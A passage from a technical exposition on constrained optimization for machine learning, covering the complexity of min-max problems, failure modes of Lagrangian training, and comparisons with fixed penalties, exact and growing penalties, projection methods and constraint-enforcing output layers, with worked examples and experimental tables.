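A solution always exists in this range, so the difficulty is in finding it. The complexity class PPAD, mentioned earlier with the proxy game, describes such problems. Its standard example is a graph with $2^N$ nodes, where each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute the next and the previous node. One known node has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a path that must end somewhere. The task is to find the end of that path, or either end of any other path. Following the arrows from the known node always works, but with $N=100$ the path could have $10^{30}$ nodes.

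A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, so PPAD-hardness shows that a problem is intractable only on the assumption that none exists. A query bound needs no such assumption. It limits how few times an algorithm can query the value or gradient of $f$, however much it computes between queries. It applies only to algorithms that learn about $f$ through such queries, which include gradient descent-ascent.

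### From linked choices to separate ones

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete when linear constraints link the two players' choices. This holds even if $\ell$, $G$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ grow only polynomially with the number of variables, $d$. They also proved unconditionally that the number of queries needed in the worst case is exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, $\ell$, $G$ and $d$. For minimisation alone, gradient descent needs a number of queries proportional to $\ell/\varepsilon$ to find an approximate local minimum of a function with a bounded range. Gradient descent cannot cycle because each sufficiently small step lowers the loss, whereas descent-ascent has no quantity that falls at every step.

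This left open how much of the difficulty came from the link between the players. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, showed that the link does most of the work. Their function is only

$$f(x,y)=(x-y)^\top(Dx+c),$$

with a fixed matrix $D$ and vector $c$, and the constraints keep $y$ close to $x$. Both players' gradients then nearly follow $Dx+c$, so a solution of the game solves an equation-like problem that is already PPAD-hard. The hardness holds for constant $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It begins at $\delta$ of about $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/G$, where the earlier proof needed about $d^{30}\varepsilon/G$. This $f$ has the form of a Lagrangian, with a quadratic objective and linear constraint functions, so linearity in $y$ gives no protection once the players' choices are linked.

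When each player can independently pick any point in its own hypercube $[0,1]^d$, the complexity of finding an $\varepsilon$-stationary point was open until February 2026, when *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved the problem PPAD-hard. No algorithm can therefore solve it in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ unless PPAD = P. The proof was difficult because nothing in this setting forces $y$ to stay near $x$, and in a zero-sum game, if one player tries to imitate the other, the other has a reason to move away. The paper gets around this by embedding one hard problem inside another. If the players stay apart, their positions give a solution to the first problem, and if they come together, their positions give a solution to the second.

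That proof gave no query bound. In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the number of queries required is exponential in $d$ even when $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially with $d$.

Both earlier 2026 proofs used very complicated functions, which left open whether simple ones were easier. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials over the hypercube, again with $\varepsilon$ shrinking polynomially. The result holds even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. But a polynomially small $\varepsilon$ can still be extremely small. The concurrent *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) has a theorem for cubic polynomials that requires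 $\varepsilon<n^{-39}$, where $n$ is the problem size. At $n=10$, $\varepsilon$ must be below $10^{-39}$, which is far finer than the precision of any training run.

The October result concerns the smallest possible game, in which each player chooses one number between 0 and 1. A grid search solves it with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, so moderate accuracy is easy. It was an open question whether the number of queries could grow only polynomially with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it does for bisection, which reaches an accuracy of $10^{-12}$ in about 40 steps. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries, or about a million for an accuracy of $10^{-12}$ if the constant is 1. They also prove that the problem is hard for CLS, a class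 inside PPAD that includes finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation. A fast algorithm is therefore unlikely even with full access to the function's formula, though this assumes that some problems in CLS have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is unproven.

### Why the Lagrangian game is easier

The hardness results do not carry over directly to the Lagrangian game. Those for separate choices all require a function that is non-concave in $y$, but the Lagrangian is linear, and therefore concave, in the multipliers. The players' choices are also not linked, because the cap $R$ on the multipliers does not depend on the model and the constraint $g(\theta)\le0$ appears only in the payoff.

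Some variants lose this protection. If a neural network sets the multipliers, as in the method of Narasimhan and colleagues, the Lagrangian is generally non-concave in that network's parameters. A cap on the multipliers that changed with the model would make one player's allowed choices depend on the other's.

For games that are non-convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analyse gradient descent-ascent with unequal step sizes. The model player moves much more slowly, so the multiplier player can stay close to its best reply. The algorithm returns a model drawn at random from the run. Lin and colleagues measure its quality by the function

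$$\Phi(\theta)=\max_{\lambda}\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=g_0(\theta)+R\max\{0,g_1(\theta),\dots,g_m(\theta)\},$$

where the second form is the one for a Lagrangian with cap $R$. Finding the global minimum of $\Phi$ is NP-hard in general, so they look for a stationary point.

The function $\Phi$ has a kink at the edge of the feasible set, which makes the usual test for a small gradient too strict. For $|x|$, for example, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the exact minimum. Lin and colleagues instead take the gradient of a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

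$$\min_w\{\Phi(w)+\ell\|w-\theta\|^2\}.$$

If this gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, then some point within $\varepsilon/(2\ell)$ of $\theta$ is nearly stationary for $\Phi$ itself. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Exact gradients | Gradients from random batches |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed gradient descent-ascent | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
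| Best known methods | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
| Lower bound | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and every constant equal to 1, these evaluation counts range from a million to $10^{16}$. The first methods to reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ solved a series of auxiliary problems in nested loops. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) reaches the same rate with no inner loop and at most three gradient evaluations per step. These results also assume smoothness, which networks with rectified linear units violate. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extends its analysis to some nonsmooth games.

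*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves the lower bounds. They are unconditional, but they cover only algorithms that leave each variable at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry for it. The hard examples in the proof are also quadratic in the maximizing player's variable $y$, so a game that is linear in the multipliers could be easier.

A high cap makes the guarantees more expensive. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which $\Phi$ at the starting model exceeds its lowest value, the best bounds are proportional to

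$$\ell^2R\,\Delta\,\varepsilon^{-3}\quad\text{and}\quad \ell^3R^2\Delta\,\varepsilon^{-6}.$$

The multipliers also scale the curvature of the constraints, so $\ell$ may grow with the cap $R$. If $\ell$ grows in proportion to $R$, doubling $R$ multiplies the bounds by 8 and 32, not counting any increase in $\Delta$.

### Stationary and infeasible

A low cap can instead make $\Phi$ lowest at an infeasible point. In the earlier $x^2$ example, this happens with any cap below the correct multiplier of 2, while any cap above 2 gives the correct answer.

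Sometimes no finite cap is high enough. *A Feasible-Direction-Type Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Infeasible Starts* (2026) notes that the usual multiplier conditions can fail at a local solution unless the constraints satisfy a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. They fail in the earlier problem of minimising $x$ subject to $x^2\le0$, because the constraint has zero slope at the only feasible point.

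Non-convex constraints can also trap the model far from the feasible set, whatever the cap. Consider minimising $(x-1)^2$ subject to

$$x^3-3x+3\le0.$$

The feasible points are those below about −2.10. At $x=1$ the constraint function equals 1, so the model is infeasible and the multiplier rises to its cap. The model does not move, because the objective and the constraint function both have zero slope there. With small enough steps, models that start nearby also settle at $x=1$. A higher multiplier only makes it harder to leave, because the model must pass $x=-1$, where the constraint function is 5, to reach a feasible point.

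This is an infeasible stationary point, where small changes to the model do not reduce the violation to first order. It satisfies the test for a stationary point of $\Phi$ with $\varepsilon=0$, so the rates in the table do not rule it out. The augmented Lagrangian does not help, because the slope of its penalty is proportional to the slope of the constraint function, which is zero. *Complexity Analysis of Convex Majorization Schemes for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes this as a typical problem for augmented Lagrangian methods that solve each model step only to a stationary point, as neural network training does at best.

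If the multipliers reach their cap, the model may be violating a constraint. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a test that both players must pass, and their method finds a pair that passes after about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ gradient evaluations. If a pair passes and the multipliers sum to less than the cap, every violation is at most $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the multiplier player could still gain by raising a multiplier. In the trap at $x=1$, the pair passes only because the multiplier has reached its cap. An engineer cannot tell from the multiplier alone whether the cap is too low, the requirements contradict each other or the model is stuck. *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (2020) points out that feasible points may exist elsewhere even when an algorithm has found a local minimum of the violation.

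### Finding any feasible model

We can't expect any algorithm to escape every such trap quickly. *Ghost Penalties in Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2017) explains that finding a feasible point essentially requires globally minimizing the constraint violation, which is generally non-convex. Its method therefore guarantees only either a stationary point of the constrained problem or an infeasible stationary point of the violation.

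Even simple constraints can make it hard to find a feasible point. For numbers between 0 and 1, the constraint $x_i(1-x_i)\le0$ forces each $x_i$ to be 0 or 1, which can stand for false and true. The condition "a or b or not c" then becomes $x_c-x_a-x_b\le0$. Constraints of these two kinds can encode any instance of 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying many such three-part conditions at once. Finding a feasible point is therefore NP-hard, even without an objective.

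The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither NP-hardness nor the PPAD results and query bounds above depend on that hypothesis. The refutation also does not make feasibility easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

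Guaranteeing feasibility requires further assumptions. The most common kind rules out infeasible stationary points, for example by requiring the violation to have a steep slope wherever it is large. Under such an assumption, *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) finds an approximate stationary point of the constrained problem with a complexity of about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) also assumes there are no infeasible stationary points, and obtains an exactly feasible model with a complexity of about $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The trap at $x=1$ violates these assumptions, and for a neural network nobody can check in advance whether they hold.

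The method in *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods* needs no steepness condition if it starts from a feasible point, which is easier to arrange, though its complexity rises to about $\varepsilon^{-4}$. For example, a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies a limit on the difference between approval rates, and a robot that stands still may satisfy a limit on collisions. A feasible start does not give plain gradient descent-ascent the same guarantee, because the model can leave the feasible set while the multipliers are still low and then get stuck outside it.

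## Comparison with fixed penalties

Many engineers avoid the second player and its difficulties altogether. They add each constraint function to the loss with a weight chosen before training, and minimise the sum:

$$\min_\theta\; g_0(\theta)+\sum_i c_i\,g_i(\theta),\qquad c_i\ge0.$$

Training with a fixed penalty is a special case of the game. Ramirez and colleagues point out that gradient descent-ascent becomes penalised training when the multipliers' step size is zero, because each multiplier then keeps its starting value.

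With a fixed penalty weight, the constraint level also has no effect on training. For the robot, the penalty is $c\,(C(\theta)-25)$, and its gradient, $c\,\nabla C(\theta)$, does not depend on the limit of 25. Training with the same weight would produce the same robot if the limit were 250. In the game, the level does affect training because it determines whether the multiplier rises or falls.

### When a fixed weight is enough

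A fixed penalty works if the problem is convex and the correct multipliers are already known. The constrained solution then minimises the penalised loss, which is the right-hand inequality in the definition of a saddle point. In the $x^2$ example, a penalty weight of 2 gives $x=1$.

Even then, the solution may be only one of many minimisers. For example, if we minimise $-x$ subject to $x\le1$, the correct weight of 1 makes the penalised loss constant, so every $x$ minimises it. Any other weight sends $x$ to plus or minus infinity. A strictly convex objective rules out multiple minimisers.

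The larger difficulty is that the correct weight depends on the solution. If the constraint in the $x^2$ example is $x\ge b$, the correct weight is $2b$, so doubling $b$ doubles the correct weight. The weight also depends on units. Measuring a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds makes the correct weight 1,000 times smaller. The best step size for a multiplier depends on units too, but a poor step size makes training slow or unstable, whereas a poor weight gives the solution to a different problem.

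### A problem that no weight can solve

For non-convex problems there may be no correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

$$\min_{x\in[0,\pi/2]}\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sin x\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

On this interval the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest feasible point, $x=\arcsin\varepsilon$. Its multiplier is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the solution is $\pi/6$ (about 0.524), the objective is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

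The penalised loss with weight $c$ is $\cos x+c\sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x-c\sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so the loss is strictly concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. The loss equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. Any weight below 1 therefore gives $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. Any weight above 1 gives 0, which satisfies the constraint with unnecessary slack and has the largest objective value on the interval. At $c=1$ both endpoints are minimisers. No weight, including the correct multiplier, gives the constrained optimum $\arcsin\varepsilon$.

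This follows from the shape of the trade-off curve, the quarter circle that $(\cos x,\sin x)$ traces as $x$ varies. Minimising a weighted sum of the two coordinates means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve. Because the curve bulges away from the origin, the last point of contact is always an endpoint. The duality gap for $\varepsilon=0.5$ is $0.866-0.5=0.366$.

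Plain gradient descent-ascent also fails on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on $\varepsilon$, it either circles the solution or stops at an endpoint. With the damped updates described earlier and a damping coefficient of 12, it found the solution at every constraint level they tested. For small steps, the coefficient must exceed $(1-\varepsilon^2)^{-3/2}$, which is about 1.5 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 4.6 at $\varepsilon=0.8$, and 12.1 at $\varepsilon=0.9$, where a coefficient of 12 would be too small. The damped method can solve a problem that fixed penalties cannot, but someone must still choose a suitable damping coefficient.

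### Twenty weights against twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues compared how hard the two methods are to tune on a small classification task. The data were 400 points in the plane, half in each of two classes that a straight line could separate. The constraint required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Because only half of the points belonged to that class, the model had to give up some accuracy to comply. The average probability is smooth in the parameters, so both methods could use its gradient directly and differed only in how they set the constraint's weight.

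The experiments used the same 20 values for the penalty weight and for the multiplier step size. These were zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, each about 2.15 times the previous one. Every run lasted 10,000 steps. The table shows a selection.

| Value | Class 0, as penalty weight | Accuracy | Class 0, as step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
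| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The model trained with the nearest weight satisfied the constraint and had an accuracy of 74%, ten points lower than with the multiplier method. The five step sizes that failed were zero and the four smallest positive ones, which raised the multiplier too slowly for it to reach its correct value in time.

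Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a good weight. Nearly all of the successful multiplier runs ended with a multiplier of 1.83, between the grid points 1 and 2.15. If the probability rises steadily between those points, a weight must be within about 3% of the correct value to come within one point of the target. The step sizes that worked ranged from 0.00215 to 100. This is strong evidence that the step size was easier to tune on this task, but the model had only three parameters and used exact gradients, so it avoided the batch noise that makes multipliers hard to control in larger networks.

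### Searching for a sparsity target

An engineer would usually adjust the penalty weight after each run instead of trying a fixed grid. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small network trained on MNIST. They wanted 50% of the network's weights to remain active, to within one percentage point. They searched by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible penalty weights on a logarithmic scale, and needed at least six full training runs.

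Ramirez and colleagues repeated the search and needed seven runs. The first two, with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, gave densities of 84.5% and 25.3%. The next five gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a weight of 0.221. Gallego-Posada and colleagues showed that training with a constraint can reach such targets in a single run.

Seven runs were necessary only because the density had to be close to 50%. The second run already met a limit of at most 50%. Ramirez and colleagues say that its extra sparsity reduced performance, but all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the search takes many runs than that overshooting reduces performance.

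A suitable penalty weight is harder to find for larger networks. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet18 on small photographs, its density stayed above 80% while the penalty weight rose by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly fell below 40%. Setting a limit for each layer would require a separate penalty weight for each, and changing one weight could affect the other layers. The constrained method handled 48 such limits at once in ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

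| Density limit | Density, one overall limit | Error | Density, 48 layer limits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.4% | 24.7% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 70.8% | 25.5% | 70.4% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 27.5% | 50.7% | 27.9% |
| 30% | 30.3% | 29.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% |

All eight networks ended 0.2 to 1.4 points above their limits. Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that their dual restarts can cause small violations. A designer with a strict limit would have to aim a little below it.

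Updating the multipliers takes little extra time. In timings by Ramirez and colleagues, it added 5.2% to the median run on the 70% task and 1.6% on a sparsity task. With five runs per method, both differences were about as small as the ordinary variation between runs. A penalised sparsity run took 8.17 minutes and a constrained one 8.30, so replacing a search of seven penalised runs with one constrained run would save about 49 minutes. The constrained method saves less time if the multiplier's step size or damping also needs several attempts.

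### Penalties on violations only

With a fixed penalty, satisfying a constraint with room to spare lowers the loss, because $g_i(\theta)$ is then negative. Classical penalty methods prevent this by replacing $g_i(\theta)$ with $\max\{0,g_i(\theta)\}$ or its square, and Ramirez and colleagues exclude these methods from their criticism. The table compares the three forms on the $x^2$ problem, whose solution is $x=1$. The quadratic penalty is half the weight times the squared violation.

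| Weight | Fixed penalty | Quadratic penalty on violation | Absolute penalty on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.98 | 1 |

The quadratic penalty approaches the solution as the weight grows but never reaches it, because its force on the model equals the weight times the violation. Holding the model at $x=1$ takes a force of 2, the correct multiplier, but the violation there is zero, so the penalty exerts no force. Platt and Barr objected in 1987 that the method does not guarantee that the constraints hold. A very high weight makes the violation small but causes the ill-conditioning described earlier. The augmented Lagrangian and the damped multiplier updates don't need such a high weight, because the multiplier still exerts a force when the violation is zero.

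The absolute penalty gives the exact solution at any weight of at least 2, which makes it an exact penalty. It also solves the cosine problem if its weight is large enough. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the loss $\cos x+p\max\{0,\sin x-0.5\}$ is lowest at $\arcsin\varepsilon$ for every weight $p$ above $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73). The fixed penalty that fails on this problem therefore does so because it rewards slack, not because its weight is constant.

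Jastrzębski and Pytlak (2026), in *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems*, prove that local minima of the penalised problem are also local minima of the constrained one when the penalty weight exceeds some finite value. Their proof requires a constraint qualification, which for inequalities means that from every permitted point, some permitted direction lowers all the constraint functions. The cosine problem fails this condition at $x=\pi/2$, where the constraint function has zero slope. With a weight of 2, gradient descent from any point above about 1.11 still ends at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint.

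An exact penalty also has a kink at the edge of the feasible set. In the $x^2$ problem with a weight of 100, the slope jumps from −98 to 2 at $x=1$. With a step size of 0.01, a single step from just below 1 lands near 1.98. A weight below a certain threshold leaves a violation, but that threshold depends on multipliers that nobody knows in advance, and a weight far above it can cause overshoots like this one. Jastrzębski and Pytlak leave the choice of weight to other work.

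For noisy gradients, they prove that mirror descent converges from any starting point, but only if the penalised problem is variationally coherent. This means that, from every point that is not already a best solution, a small step straight towards a best solution lowers the loss. The cosine problem does not meet this condition, because with a weight of 2, a small step from $x=1.3$ towards $\pi/6$ raises the loss. There is no general reason to expect a neural network to meet it.

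### A weight that grows during training

The usual way to avoid choosing a penalty weight is to start low and raise it in stages. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) analyse this method in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, for problems where each training example has its own constraint. Each stage uses stochastic gradient descent to minimise the loss plus a quadratic penalty on violations, and the next stage continues from the result with a higher weight.

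Their theorem assumes that the weight grows without limit, that the expected size of the gradient at the end of each stage shrinks to zero, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Then, with probability one, the sequence of models has a limit point, meaning a model that the sequence keeps returning to ever more closely. This limit point is feasible and satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum if the gradients of all the constraints it violates or satisfies with equality are linearly independent. The linear independence requirement excludes infeasible traps such as the earlier one for $x^3-3x+3\le0$, where the model gets stuck at $x=1$ because the constraint function has zero slope there.

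They also bound the number of gradient steps in each stage. The bound is roughly proportional to the weight and inversely proportional to the square of the target gradient size, so doubling the weight and halving the target multiplies it by about eight, other things being equal. The bound assumes that the gradients for individual examples vanish wherever the full gradient does, and it contains constants that are usually unknown. The guarantee therefore doesn't require a best-response oracle, but it ensures only a stationary point in the limit and gives no practical rule for when to stop.

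Lanzillotta and colleagues' theorem does not cover the absolute penalty, but they used it in their experiments because the quadratic penalty was less stable and left tiny violations on nearly every example. In one test, they trained a network to classify MNIST digits while reconstructing each image with an error of at most 0.01. They compared growing weights with fixed penalties on the reconstruction error. The table gives test results, averaged over three runs of 250 passes through the data.

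| Weight | Accuracy | Images within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 97.7% | 18.0% |
| Fixed at 100 | 97.1% | 68.6% |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| From 100, growing 0.5% per pass | 97.0% | 68.1% |
| From 100, growing 1% per pass | 96.5% | 73.8% |
| From 100, growing 2% per pass | 95.3% | 74.6% |

The model trained with a fixed weight of 1,000 was more accurate than the one trained with the fastest-growing weight, and it met the limit on more images. But growing weights made the results less sensitive to the initial choice of weight. At 1% growth, starting weights from 10 to 1,000 left between 53% and 75% of images within the limit, whereas fixed weights in the same range left between 18% and 83%. On the training data, growing weights also left smaller violations on average than fixed weights that satisfied a similar share of the constraints.

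A second test hid a 200-bit message in chest X-rays. Too much distortion could make the images useless for diagnosis, so Lanzillotta and colleagues set a minimum image quality, measured in decibels. They then ran a classifier for 14 conditions on the marked images and scored how well it ranked patients with each condition above those without it, with 1 as a perfect score. A baseline with one fixed weight on distortion lowered these scores by 0.036 to 0.200. With a minimum of 30 decibels, the scores fell by at most 0.023. With 40 decibels, they changed by no more than 0.002, though the hidden messages contained more errors. The test did not include heavier fixed weights, which might have protected the images just as well. However, the designers could set 40 decibels directly, while finding the equivalent weight would have taken trial and error.

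### Preferences, convenience and adequate results

Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties only when a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty suits a preference that has no meaningful threshold, where a constraint would impose an arbitrary limit. For example, an engineer may prefer small network weights because they tend to help on new data, but no particular size separates acceptable networks from unacceptable ones.

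Fixed penalties are also simple, since they need only one loss and one familiar optimiser. Ramirez and colleagues reply that multipliers can use almost the same training program. This is true of the code, but it understates the work of controlling oscillation and batch noise. For a single requirement and a model that trains in minutes, trying several penalty weights may take less effort than learning to control the multipliers. Learning to control them becomes more worthwhile when each run takes a lot of compute or there are many requirements.

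Many people who use penalties get adequate results after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. Their objection holds if nobody checks the requirement. But if an engineer tests every model against it and rejects those that fail, a penalised model that passes is as compliant as a constrained one. Penalties still need extra runs to tune the weight, and on non-convex problems there may be no weight that gives the best compliant model.

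### Making a relaxed limit visible

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Suppose a manufacturer has promised that its robots will average at most 25 unsafe events per episode, and a faster robot would help sales. With a fixed penalty, an engineer can lower the weight from 0.3 to 0.2, which looks like ordinary tuning, and then report only the robot's speed. With a constraint, the engineer would have to raise the limit from 25 to 30, and anyone who reads the specification could see and dispute the change.

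This is a good argument for stating a limit, but a weaker one for any particular training method. The manufacturer could publish the limit of 25, train with fixed penalties and scrap every design that exceeds it. Constrained training can also loosen the requirement without changing the specification. If the multiplier has a low cap or training stops early, the finished robot may average 27 although the stated limit is still 25. With either method, outsiders need a measurement of the finished robot to know whether it complies. The constraint's practical advantage is that the training program uses the published limit directly, so nobody has to translate it into a weight that outsiders can't interpret.

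## Comparison with projection and other feasibility methods

Penalties and multipliers both work through the loss, so the model can violate a requirement during training and sometimes afterwards. Projection and other feasibility methods instead move the model back whenever it leaves the feasible set, or build it so that it cannot leave. These methods work very well when the feasible set has a simple shape, but fairness and safety requirements on deep networks rarely produce one. Practical substitutes for these methods solve a simplified problem at each step, with weaker guarantees.

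### Moving back to the nearest feasible point

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then a projection:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\theta-\eta\nabla g_0(\theta)\big),\qquad \Pi(w)=\arg\min_{v\text{ feasible}}\|v-w\|^2.$$

Suppose the only constraint is that the parameter vector $w$ has length at most $r$, so the feasible set is a ball. Projection moves any point $w$ outside the ball to $r\,w/\|w\|$ and leaves other points unchanged. Suppose we minimize half the squared distance to $(3,4)$ over two parameters, with $r=1$. From $(0,1)$, a gradient step of 0.5 leads to $(1.5,2.5)$, which has length 2.92, and projection shrinks it to $(0.51,0.86)$. The next round gives $(0.59,0.81)$, close to the solution at $(0.6,0.8)$. Every projected point is feasible, and the method has no multiplier that could oscillate.

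The projection was easy because a ball has a formula for its nearest point. If the requirement is a limit on the gap between two groups' average losses, the projection of a network $\theta$ is the solution of

$$\min_w\|w-\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(w)\le0\;\text{ for each }i.$$

The projection problem has the same constraints as the original problem but a simpler objective. Checking the constraints requires running the network on the data. The feasible set is also not convex in the parameters, and even finding a feasible point can be NP-hard. Training would have to solve this problem after every gradient step. Lagrange multipliers could solve it, but that would mean running the two-player game as an inner loop. Ramirez and colleagues also observe that projection exploits structure that deep learning problems often lack.

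An exact projection would be useful because it could reach a feasible point even where gradient methods get stuck. In the earlier problem with the constraint $x^3-3x+3\le0$, they get stuck at $x=1$, whereas projection would move directly to the nearest feasible point, at about −2.10. We can find that point by searching along a line because there is only one parameter, but there is no comparable search for a model with millions of parameters.

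The Frank-Wolfe method avoids the projection but not the need for a simple feasible set. It finds the feasible point $s$ that minimises $\nabla g_0(\theta)\cdot s$, then moves part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\theta+\gamma s.$$

In the ball example, the gradient at $(0,1)$ is $(-3,-3)$, so $s=(0.71,0.71)$, and $\gamma=0.5$ gives $(0.35,0.85)$. The new point is feasible because a convex set contains every average of its points. The method saves computation when minimising a linear function over the set is easier than projecting onto it, as it is for some limits on weight matrices. For a fairness constraint on a network, the set is not convex, and the linear problem is as hard as the projection.

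### Layers that correct each prediction

A network's outputs are far fewer than its parameters, and requirements on them often have a simple shape. A final layer can then project each output. Let $y$ be the output for input $x$, and suppose that it must satisfy $a(x)^\top y\le b(x)$, where the coefficients may depend on the input. The nearest permitted output is

$$y-\frac{a(x)}{\|a(x)\|^2}\max\{0,\;a(x)^\top y-b(x)\}.$$

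*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the network's first output must be at least as large as its second. The correction layer changes $(3,5)$ to $(4,4)$. Gradients can pass through the layer's formula, so the network trains on its corrected outputs.

With several linear constraints, the nearest point generally has no formula. HardNet uses a different correction, which for upper limits $Ay\le b$ is

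$$y-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}\max\{0,\;Ay-b\}.$$

HardNet corrects the network's output by moving the value of each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaving the values of the others unchanged. For example, suppose that $y_1\le1$ and $y_1+y_2\le1$, and the network outputs $(0,3)$. HardNet returns $(0,1)$, which keeps $y_1$ at zero, although $(-1,2)$ also satisfies the constraints and is closer to the original output. The corrected output satisfies the constraints for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, provided that the constraints are compatible and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more rows than outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that if the uncorrected networks can approximate every function in some class, the corrected ones can approximate every function in that class that obeys the constraints.

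One test of the layer used a simulated vehicle steering past two obstacles. A standard technique from control theory turned the requirement that the vehicle never enter an obstacle into a linear limit on the steering command at each moment. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Cost of the path | Largest violation | Test time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms | 256 min |
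| Penalty on violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms | 255 min |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms | 370 min |
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms | none |

HardNet's paths scored 8% worse on the control objective than those trained with a penalty, but they never broke the limit. The limit is stricter than avoiding a collision, so a controller can break it without hitting anything, and the penalised controller also appeared to avoid the obstacles in the published example. HardNet's guarantee of staying within the limit depends on knowing exactly how the vehicle responds to commands, because the limit is calculated from that response.

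Newer layers relax HardNet's conditions. *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of linear constraints, whether or not they are independent. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by repeatedly replacing them with linear approximations and taking a damped step towards satisfying them. If the requirement is $y^2\le1$ and the network outputs 2, a damping of 0.3 gives 1.26, 1.04 and 1.003 in three steps. With more steps, the output gets as close to the limit as desired but stays slightly outside it. The paper's convergence theorem also requires damping above 11 in this example, which would make the steps much smaller.

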